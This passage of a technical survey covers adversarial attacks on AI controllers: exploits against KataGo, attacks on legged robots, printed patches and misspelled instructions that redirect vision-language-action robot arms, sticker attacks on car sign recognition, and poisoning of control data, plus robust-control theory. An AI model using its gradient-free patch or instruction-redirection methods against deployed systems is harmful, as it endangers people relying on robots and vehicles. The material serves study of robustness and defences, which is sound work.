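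Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then had run longer and with more positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

The third defence was a new type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* also suspected that convolutions caused the weakness, and said that Wu's repairs only moved it elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer,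 a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
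| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. When Wu added positions from this attack and the first cyclic attack to KataGo's training, the gift attack's win rate dropped from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network came after this fix.

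The nine rounds made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo points. The original version won 66% of games against the defended one, though both remained far stronger than any human. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114. The defence gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker won most games when the defender used 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but almost none at 4,096.

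Using a vision transformer reduced playing strength more. It needed about 32,768 visits to play at the level of the best humans, while the December 2023 KataGo was superhuman with 64. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Convolutions are therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

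### Results from other games

Wang and colleagues describe independent work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained opponents against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero. These opponents won 90% of games against AlphaZero when it played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

More recent experiments have found the same gap between ordinary performance and performance against a trained attacker. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defence had only one training run.

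In cooperative games, an attacker can ruin the result simply by refusing to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that avoids this self-sabotage. In a coin-collecting game, the method found a partner that reduced a self-play controller's reward from 240 to 4.6. The controller had come to rely on both players moving around each other clockwise.

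*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a different attacker, one that can remove some of the victim's available actions. In a family of small poker games, the advantage of well-chosen removals over random ones grew from 2.2-fold to 4.8-fold as the number of states increased from 50 to 5,531. The victims did not recover with further training, but some of the loss may be unavoidable, since even a perfect player can do worse with fewer options.

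Training an attacker takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a test that needs less because it doesn't train an opponent. MADRID searches for a varied set of game situations in which a controller fails.

### Average skill and worst-case skill

A controller's average skill is its mean chance of beating the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case skill is its lowest chance of beating any possible opponent. KataGo is strong evidence that practical self-play in Go can produce superhuman average skill but poor worst-case skill, even though idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, and a convolutional network that they trained for comparison, became more vulnerable to the original attacker as the programs grew stronger.

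The rarity of cyclic positions may explain why the weakness survived training. Suppose a weakness comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000 and always loses the game. Removing it would raise the average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Rarity gives no protection against an attacker, however, who can make the same weakness come up in nearly every game. It is still disputed whether enough training on cyclic positions would remove the weakness.

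There is some evidence that KataGo can be defended against these attacks. It quickly learned to beat every fixed attacker it trained against. Wang and colleagues found that attacking the repaired program took more compute for the same gain in win rate, and they think that much more of this training might mean that exploiting KataGo takes impractical amounts of compute. Most of the successful attacks also belong to one family. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained attack and the attack on the vision transformer were both still cyclic. One persistent weakness should be easier to repair than many unrelated ones, though the gift attack is not part of this family.

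KataGo learns too little from each example. Human players see the cyclic attacks as the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to new variants. Nor have attacks come to require more compute relative to KataGo's own training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 10% of the compute used to train the network it beat. Training the attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, about 9% of KataGo's training compute, which had almost doubled by then.

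Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. They suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, since the attackers took 18 times as much as the defender. Other options are training methods that use a varied population of players, and programs that keep learning while someone is trying to exploit them. The problem largely disappears on small boards. KataGo's developer regards 8 × 8 Go as tentatively solved, and the new attackers' characteristic tricks worked only on boards of 11 × 11 or larger. A controller that plays almost perfectly leaves little to exploit, but few practical tasks are simple enough for near-perfect control.

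## Tests on physical robots and vehicles

An attack that works in a simulator may fail on a real machine, because a simulator only approximates the physics, a camera blurs and recolours whatever an attacker prints, and a commercial product may have features that a research model lacks. Researchers have therefore tried some attacks on walking robots, robot arms and cars. In some of these tests, a printed object misleads the controller through a real camera. In others, the researchers insert false data in software, as Fan and colleagues did with their mobile robot.

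### Legged robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal, including one that a team had used to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in real underground environments. Shi and colleagues trained an attacker in simulation that received the same observations as the controller and acted every 0.02 seconds. It could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3° about each axis, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each of these disturbances could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

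The attacker's reward favoured making the robot fall. On a simpler controller, Shi and colleagues also tried the usual method of reversing the controller's own reward, but that attacker never toppled the robot. It learned to cause bad walking instead, because a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, while a fallen one scores zero.

On the real robot, the researchers used only false commands and false orientation readings, because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3°, but stayed up when they scaled the errors down to 2°. Both results matched the simulation. To protect the hardware, they stopped the attack before the robot hit the floor. They do not report how many hardware trials they ran.

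Errors of this size are realistic. Even without an attacker, the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3° as it walked across a flat indoor floor. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is not negligible. However, the attacker also timed the errors to the robot's movements and combined them with bad commands. In simulation, the attacker could not topple the competition-winning controller with commands, orientation errors or pushes alone, but any two together were enough. An intruder would therefore need access to both the command link and the orientation estimate, and a natural failure would require an unlucky coincidence.

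Ordinary testing can easily miss such a weakness. Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests on the simpler controller in simulation, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker, with the same maximum force, toppled it every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands, and only three succeeded.

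The researchers then trained the competition-winning controller further, with the learned attacker present 5% of the time. New attackers using errors of up to 5° failed to topple it, both in simulation and on the real robot. A stronger attack might still succeed. In simulation, the same attack method also toppled a robot whose controller planned its steps with a hand-written physical model, so the original vulnerability was not limited to neural networks.

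### Objects that disrupt robot arms

An attacker can disrupt a vision-language-action model by placing an object in view of its cameras. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a ball with a radius of 3 cm, whose surface texture they computed in a simulator using only the outputs of two models, Pi0 and RDT. Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and on how cluttered the scene was. The researchers then printed the ball and placed it in front of a real two-armed Aloha robot. On the five tasks they tested, the drop in success was about four-fifths as large as in simulation.

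*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes a hardware test in which the model OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE robot arm. The researchers mounted a flat printed patch, 18 cm on each side, facing the camera above the arm. The attacker could query the model and use internal information such as its attention maps, which show which parts of the image the model associates with each word, but could not alter the model. The attacker computed the patch's pattern from the start of an episode. The pattern drew the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushed the arm towards a sharply curved path.

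| Model and task | Attack | Trials per condition | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, five tasks | Textured ball | Not reported | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Pi0, five tasks | Textured ball | Not reported | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| OpenVLA, put a bottle in a pot | Printed patch | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| OpenVLA, move a toy between bowls | Printed patch | 50 | 58% | 8% |

Chance cannot explain the OpenVLA results, because a 12% success rate over 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%, far below 72%. It is less certain how much of the drop came from the computed pattern. Any unfamiliar object might confuse these models, and neither team repeated the hardware test with a plain ball or a blank card. Even without an attack, random lighting, changed materials and irrelevant objects in Yang and colleagues' simulator cut Pi0's average success from about three-quarters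 to just over a third.

Yang and colleagues' other simulations suggest that the texture does matter. When they optimised it only to make the arm's movements jerky, the ball lowered success by about 8 to 12 points. The full texture on the same ball lowered it by 31 to 40 points, so the presence of a ball probably explains less than a third of the simulated effect. The effect also depended on the ball staying in view. When only one of the robot's three cameras could see it, success fell by 14 to 19 points. A ball with a radius of 5 cm did less harm than the smaller one because it often extended beyond the edge of the image.

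### Designing a pattern for changing views

If an attacker computes a pattern for a single image, it may stop working as soon as the camera or the light moves. The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern's average effect over many random changes:

choose P to minimise the average of L(T(P)) over random T

Here P is the pattern and T is a random change to its appearance. The loss L is low when the robot fails its task or strays far from its normal path. Yang and colleagues rotated the pattern by any angle, scaled it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, shifted it around the ball, and varied its contrast and brightness. A detail that works from only one angle adds little to the average effect, so the optimisation tends to produce features that work from many angles. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels because printers and cameras tend to lose fine detail.

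Computing the pattern is difficult without access to the model's gradients. Yang and colleagues' texture contains 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers, and testing each number separately would take tens of thousands of robot runs for a single improvement. They instead changed all the numbers at once. They drew a random pattern Δ whose entries were all +1 or −1, ran the simulated robot with a small multiple of Δ added to the texture and again with it subtracted, and estimated the gradient as

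[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c × Δ

where c is the size of the change. This takes two runs, however many pixels there are. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors tend to cancel over many repetitions. The whole optimisation took about a week on one graphics processor.

### Transfer between models

Patches computed on one vision-language-action model often work poorly on others. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make transfer more reliable by attacking a step that many of these models share, which is locating the robot's arm in the image. They argue that a model must do this before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the network's response to the real arm and produces a similar response at the patch, so the model plans as if the arm were there.

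The tests of this attack were all in simulation, with 500 episodes for each model and set of tasks. A patch covering 5% of the image, computed on a version of OpenVLA, made that version fail every episode. On UniVLA, which has a different architecture, the patch raised the average failure rate from 5% to 74%, but the rate ranged from 25% on one set of tasks to 100% on another. On CronusVLA, it raised the average only from 8% to 21%. The patch transferred to other models better than earlier patches did, but still not reliably.

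Fu and colleagues included the kind of control condition that the hardware tests lacked. A patch of random noise raised the failure rate of the original OpenVLA version from 16% to 27%, which suggests that covering part of the image explains only a small share of an adversarial patch's effect. An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate to 66%. An attacker might therefore considerably disrupt some models with a printed photograph and no optimisation, although Fu and colleagues did not test this on a real robot.

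### Redirecting a task with a misspelling

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed a few characters of the written instruction and left the camera images unaltered. In their main example, the instruction is to put a bowl on the stove, and a small misspelling makes the robot put the bowl on a plate instead. The altered text must read like the original command and not mention the plate. An attack counts as successful only if the robot fails the original task and completes the attacker's.

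The model reads the same instruction each time it plans new actions, so one misspelling influences the whole episode. The attacker cannot judge a misspelling from the first image alone, because the robot's movements soon change what the cameras see. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore ran the robot with each promising misspelling. At every state it reached, they compared its action with the one the same model would have chosen if told plainly to use the plate. Let ε(k) be the difference between these two actions at step k. The final state after K steps then differs from the attacker's intended outcome by at most

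L[ε(K − 1) + αε(K − 2) + … + α^(K−1) ε(0)]

where L limits the effect of a change of action on the next state, and α limits how much an existing deviation can grow in one step. The sum resembles the one for the one-dimensional loop with false readings, except that here the attacker wants it to be small. If α is greater than 1, early differences count most. For a real robot these constants are hard to establish, so the researchers confirmed each attack by running it.

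In simulation, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases across nine models, changing 3.4 characters on average. These rates cover only cases in which the model could complete both the original task and the attacker's when given the plain instruction for each. The hardware tests used three models on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with up to 20 tasks and 15 trials for each task and instruction. The researchers ran the search for misspellings on the physical arm. They report that the models carried out the original instructions reliably, but that success at the same tasks collapsed under attack.

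For one model, the researchers traced the effect to the misspelled destination, a corrupted "stove" that the model splits into fragments such as "st", "a", "o" and "ve". When they replaced the network's internal activity at these fragments with its activity for the correct spelling, the first actions no longer resembled those for the plate. Replacing the activity at "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

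This points to a fairly simple defence. In one set of simulated tasks, correcting the spelling reduced the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing each instruction with the closest one on an approved list reduced it to 7.4%. The attacker could adapt to both defences. But an approved list removes much of the flexibility that makes written instructions useful. The threat is also narrower than the success rates suggest. An attacker who can edit the instruction could usually just write a different one, so a misspelling helps only if a person or a filter checks the text first.

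### Traffic signs and commercial cars

In many cars, a separate component recognizes traffic signs in the camera image, and the driver or other software decides how to respond. A recognition error therefore does not necessarily lead to a driving error. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The researchers did not know how the system worked internally, but their printed signs consistently fooled it during real driving.

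Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such success carries over to other products. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system, all of which had already worked on research models other than the ones used to design them. The researchers computed each attack on two public models and tested it on four recent cars from popular US brands, labelled C1 to C4. They drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed to respond to it.

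| Car | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Attacks that hid a stop sign | Attacks that hid a speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Sign type not supported |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | Sign type not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Sign type not supported | 0 of 6 |

Two attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original study, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

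The cars' memory may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car might detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would keep it hidden throughout in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each chance would still fool it in 65% of approaches. Successive camera images are not independent, but Wang and colleagues found that memory had a large effect on published attacks too. Some hiding attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% by the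 older measures dropped to 6.6% or less once memory was taken into account, even when the attacker knew the recognition model.

But memory cannot fully explain the results, because C1 resisted every attack without such a memory and the only car fooled, C2, had one. Differences between the recognition models probably matter too.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The 84 failed runs together are better evidence that these attacks seldom work on these cars at low speed in good light. An attacker might do better by buying the same model of car and adjusting the stickers until they worked. Even if the sign then failed to appear on the display, the car might still stop at the junction, but the researchers did not test this.

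### From a test to a real attack

Moving from a simulator to a real machine seems to weaken an attack less than moving to an unfamiliar model does. Shi and colleagues attacked the same controller in both settings and found the same result at 2° and at 3°. Yang and colleagues also kept the models the same, and their attack retained about four-fifths of its simulated effect. In the traffic-sign study, the researchers knew nothing about the target models, and most attacks failed. Fu and colleagues tested their patch only in simulation, but it still lost much of its effect on some unfamiliar models. Keeping a product's model secret may therefore offer more protection than physical conditions do. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few studies of very different machines, and the two successful attacks on C2 show that secrecy can fail.

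Researchers chose conditions that made the attacks practical to test. The walking robot was on flat ground, the patch faced the camera, and the misspelling attacks targeted only tasks that the arm could already do. The published success rates therefore do not estimate how often an attack would work in an arbitrary home, factory or street. They also do not measure how often anyone other than a researcher attempts an attack.

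## Mathematical results on what robustness costs and where it ends

An experiment can show that a controller fails under attack, but not whether any controller could have done better or how much it would have had to sacrifice to do so. When the plant is linear and its equations are known, both questions often have exact mathematical answers. For general decision processes, the answers are less complete, and some are negative.

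### Random noise and worst-case disturbances

In linear-quadratic control, the plant follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where A and B are known matrices and w is random noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target, and R sets the price of control effort. The controller with the lowest average cost simply multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. Engineers find it by solving the Riccati equation for a matrix P, where xᵀPx is the total future cost that a deviation x causes.

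For the one-dimensional plant used earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), P is a single number. If each step costs x² + u², the Riccati equation is

P = 1 + 1.21P/(1 + P)

The solution is P = 1.774, and the best controller is u = −0.703x. With noise of variance 1, its average cost is 1.774 per step.

The H-infinity norm measures how much damage an attacker can do by pushing the state. It is the largest value of

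√(total of x² + u²) / √(total of δ²)

over all sequences of pushes δ, when the plant starts at its target. For the controller u = −kx, the norm equals √(1 + k²)/(1 − |1.1 − k|). A gain of 0.703 gives 2.03, so the worst sequence of pushes has about twice its own size in its effect on the loop.

In H-infinity control, the designer looks for the controller with the smallest norm. Here that is k = 1.1, with a norm of 1.49, and the same gain best limited the effect of false readings in the earlier example. For this plant and cost function, achieving the greatest possible robustness raises the average cost in ordinary noise to 2.21, which is 25% above the minimum.

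### The small-gain theorem

The H-infinity norm also determines how wrong the model can safely be. In 1966 George Zames proved the small-gain theorem, by which two stable systems that feed into each other form a stable loop if the product of their worst magnifications is less than 1. One of the two systems can be the error in the engineer's model. With a gain of 0.703, the loop tolerates any stable modelling error whose worst magnification is below 1/2.03, or 0.49. With a gain of 1.1, the limit rises to 0.67. The error may be nonlinear and change over time, so the guarantee covers an attacker who alters the dynamics within this limit.

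The theorem also applies when one of the systems is a neural network, since it needs only a bound on the network's magnification. But the limit it sets can be much stricter than necessary. The stable plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) magnifies its input by up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the theorem guarantees stability for any controller whose magnification is below 0.1. The controller u = −kx, however, keeps this plant stable for 0 ≤ k < 1.9. The theorem's limit is lower because it has to hold whichever direction the controller pushes, and u = +0.1x would stop errors from dying out. To justify a higher limit, an engineer has to prove more about the network than a bound on its magnification. The theorem also requires both systems to be stable on their own, so it cannot be applied directly to a network that stabilises an unstable plant.

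### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

In continuous time, a linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state has a well-known safety margin. The loop stays stable as long as the actuators are more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit on their strength. But most real controllers receive noisy measurements of only part of the state, so the standard design adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state from the model and the measurements. The combination, called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, has the lowest average cost if the model is correct.

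Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this design guarantees. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His example has two states and one measurement:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

A dot means a rate of change, w is a disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies the estimated sum of the states by −f, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its predicted measurement, where

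f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both f and d are always greater than 4, so an actuator that is 6.25% too strong makes the loop unstable whatever q and σ the designer chose. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Designers choose a large q when they want tight control and a large σ when they expect large disturbances. Doyle remarks that engineers had often regarded such choices as ways to make a controller less sensitive.

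The margin also depends on where the designer expects the disturbance to enter. Suppose the design assumes that the disturbance affects only x₂, the state the actuator acts on. With q = 1 and an assumed intensity of a million, the loop then stays stable even if the actuator is six times too strong. LQG controllers are therefore not always fragile, but engineers have to check the margin of each design.

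Doyle's controller uses no neural network or learning, and its model is correct except for one number. It is fragile because the designer minimised the average cost for exactly that model. Reinforcement learning that maximises the average return in a single simulator has the same weakness, because the objective does not reward a margin that is never tested in the simulator.

### A game between controller and attacker

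Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated how much an engineer pays for protection against an attacker. They borrowed the approach from adversarial training of image classifiers, where researchers had found a similar trade-off. Their plant receives both random noise and deliberate pushes:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + δ(t)

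The attacker knows the state, the controller's action and the current noise before choosing δ(t), but not the future noise. On average over time, ‖δ(t)‖² must not exceed a budget ε. To solve this problem, they first replaced the budget with a price, so that the attacker maximises and the controller minimises the average of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²‖δ‖²

In this part of the theory, γ is the weight of the penalty on the attacker's perturbations, not the discount factor. A lower γ allows stronger attacks. A search over γ finds the value at which the attack has size exactly ε.

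The game has an explicit solution. The best controller is again a fixed matrix, and the worst attack is

δ = (γ²I − P)⁻¹P(Ax + Bu + w)

where I is the identity matrix and P now comes from a Riccati equation that includes the attacker. The expression in the last bracket is where the state would go without the push. In one dimension, the attacker simply pushes the state further in the direction in which it was already going. For the example plant with γ = 2, the push is 0.96 times the next state, so it almost doubles any deviation. If γ² is below 2.21, attacks are so cheap that no controller can keep the attacker from raising this objective without limit.

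Solving the game for several prices shows how the cost of robustness builds up:

| Price of attacking, γ | Gain k | Average cost without an attack | Worst magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.703 | 1.774 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 1.778 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.873 | 1.858 | 1.72 |
| 1.487 (the limit) | 1.1 | 2.210 | 1.49 |

At least on this plant, an engineer can get much of the benefit of robustness with a small increase in the normal cost by choosing a controller that is less than maximally robust. Reducing the worst magnification from 2.03 to 1.72, more than half of the possible reduction, raises the normal cost by less than 5%. The rest of the reduction adds another 20 percentage points.

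### When robustness is expensive

Lee and colleagues proved that the extra cost in normal operation is at most of the order

σ²γ⁻⁴ν⁻¹

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise, γ is the penalty on attacks that the engineer assumed when designing the controller, and ν measures how easily the controller can move the plant in the direction where it is hardest to move. "Of the order" omits a factor that depends on other properties of the plant and the cost function. The proof requires γ to be well above its lowest possible value, so it does not apply to the most robust controllers.

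When γ is large, planning for the attacker changes the controller's gain by an amount proportional to 1/γ². Near the optimum, the cost rises with the square of the change in gain, so the extra cost is proportional to 1/γ⁴. In the example, raising γ from 4 to 8 reduces the extra cost about 17-fold, close to the 16-fold reduction expected from this scaling.

The quantity ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian,

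W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …

which adds up the effects of control inputs over several steps. If ν is small, the controller needs a lot of effort to move the state in some direction. A robust controller reacts more strongly to every deviation, including those due to harmless noise, and on such a plant strong reactions are expensive.

Lee and colleagues illustrated this with a plant that has a position and a speed. The control input changes the speed, and at each step the position changes by ρ times the speed. With two terms in the sum, the Gramian has the rows (ρ², ρ) and (ρ, 2). Its smallest singular value falls from 0.38 at ρ = 1 to 0.044 at ρ = 0.3, which makes the factor 1/ν in the bound about nine times as large. In their calculations, the gap between the ordinary and the robust controller grew steadily as ρ fell from 1.2 to 0.3.

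They also proved a lower bound on the extra cost, of the order σ²γ⁻⁴η², where η measures how far disturbances can push the plant while the ordinary controller is running. As γ grows, the upper and lower bounds both shrink as γ⁻⁴, so the extra cost does too. The bounds' other factors can differ widely, and neither bound replaces a direct calculation for a particular plant, which is easy in the linear case.

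### Incomplete measurements

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extended the analysis to controllers that receive noisy measurements, which the attacker may also disturb. The tradeoff then also depends on observability. A plant is poorly observable if some changes in its state hardly affect the measurements. The robust filter loses more performance by being robust on such plants, just as the robust controller does on plants that are hard to move. When the plant with a position and a speed was both hard to move and hard to observe, the two effects reinforced each other.

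The theory is less complete here. In a one-dimensional estimation problem, the lower bound on the extra error was close to the true value, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. For the full problem, with incomplete measurements and an attacker, finding the best controller requires solving a set of coupled equations. Lee and colleagues do this by repeated approximation, which works well in their examples, but they know of no method proven to always converge.

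They also simulated a cart that balances a pole while a camera tracks one point on the pole. The lower this point is, the less information the measurement gives about the tilt. They designed the controllers with a linear model but tested them on the nonlinear equations, with only slight random noise and no attacker. The robust controller had a lower average cost than the LQG controller for all three camera positions, and its advantage was greatest when the point was lowest. The LQG controller is optimal only for the linear model, and the error in that model was enough to cancel its advantage. Every model is wrong to some extent, so a robust controller may have no higher average cost than an LQG controller, even without an attacker.

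A simulation of a Boeing 747's flight control, which used the same linear model for design and testing, matched the theory's predictions. The ordinary linear-quadratic controller did best in purely random noise, though the robust controller came close. The robust controller did best under a worst-case attack and when the noise had a slowly changing average, which plausibly describes wind.

### Poisoned data

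All these designs need a model, or data to build one, but some methods compute a controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs, which an attacker can alter. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, describe this as a two-level optimisation problem. The engineer chooses the controller that looks best on the altered data, and the attacker chooses the alterations, within a budget, so that this controller performs as badly as possible. The attacker knows the data and the design method but not the plant. In simulations, very small changes to the data were enough to destabilise the loop. Recordings with more varied inputs, which normally help the engineer, could make the attack more effective. The attacker's search finds only a local optimum, so the worst attack may be stronger than those simulated.

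The attacker may not need to know the design method. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers attacks that make the true plant unstable under every controller that would stabilise the plant in the false data. This is possible for the one-dimensional plant. If the attacker alters the recordings to fit x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − u(t), with the sign of the control reversed, every controller u = kx that stabilises the false plant has k between 0.1 and 2.1. On the true plant, the same controller multiplies the state by 1.1 + k at each step, which is more than 1.2. Reversing the sign takes large changes to the data, and a simple check would probably expose them. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) shows that whoever corrupts the data can also aim for a particular bad controller instead of instability. In that paper,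 the learner is the hostile party and the defender corrupts the learner's data.

In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) assume that the recordings from some sensors are protected and that an attacker can change the others without limit. They prove that no algorithm can reliably detect the attack from the recordings alone. Suppose that an unprotected sensor measures a + b, and the attacker subtracts b from every reading. The altered readings are identical to unaltered readings from a plant whose sensor measures only a. An engineer who knew what the sensor was supposed to measure could notice the change, but a purely data-driven method does not have that knowledge. Unprotected recordings are therefore useless for a worst-case guarantee, and no method can certify a safety limit on a quantity that only an unprotected sensor recorded.

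These results assume an all-powerful attacker and concern only stored data. Shinohara and colleagues avoid the limits by assuming that measurements are trustworthy once the controller is running. Their controller starts with only the protected recordings, uses new measurements to reconstruct the rest, and then switches to the full data. Under their conditions, it eventually performs as well as a controller with a correct model. An engineer would have to ensure in advance that the protected sensors are enough to determine the plant's full state.

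### The worst attack on a given controller

Video games and most robots are not linear, and their rewards are not quadratic. Zhang and colleagues proved several results for decision processes in general, using the observation attack described earlier, in which the controller acts on a false state ŝ from the allowed set B(s). If the controller π is fixed, its expected return under the worst attack satisfies

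V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward and γ is again the discount factor. In each state, the attacker picks the false state that leads to the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future return.

One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. This makes the update a contraction, so it always converges to the one correct answer. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 100.

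This calculation gives the exact worst case, which no experiment can provide. But it needs the plant's transition probabilities, and each round goes through every state and every allowed false state. That is easy for a grid world and impossible for Atari images, so researchers train attackers instead.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no memory. This does not weaken the attacker if the controller is fixed and has no memory either, because the attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best solution without memory. The assumption does matter if the controller remembers earlier observations, or if the attacker has one budget for the whole episode, as in Kumar and colleagues' version. A good attacker would then have to keep track of what the controller remembers or how much of the budget is left.

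### Three states without a best controller

Finding the best controller is harder than finding the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states arranged in a circle, S1, S2 and S3. In each state the controller can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 point for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

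Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from every starting state. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing because it takes the wrong action in every state. The attacker shows S2 when the true state is S1, so the controller stays, and shows S1 in the other two states, so the controller moves.

The same happens to every policy that always stays in at least one state and always moves in at least one other. Only two deterministic policies remain, always staying and always moving. The attacker cannot influence either, because they ignore the observation. A policy that chooses at random with the same probabilities in every state is equally immune. The returns under the worst attack are as follows:

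| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
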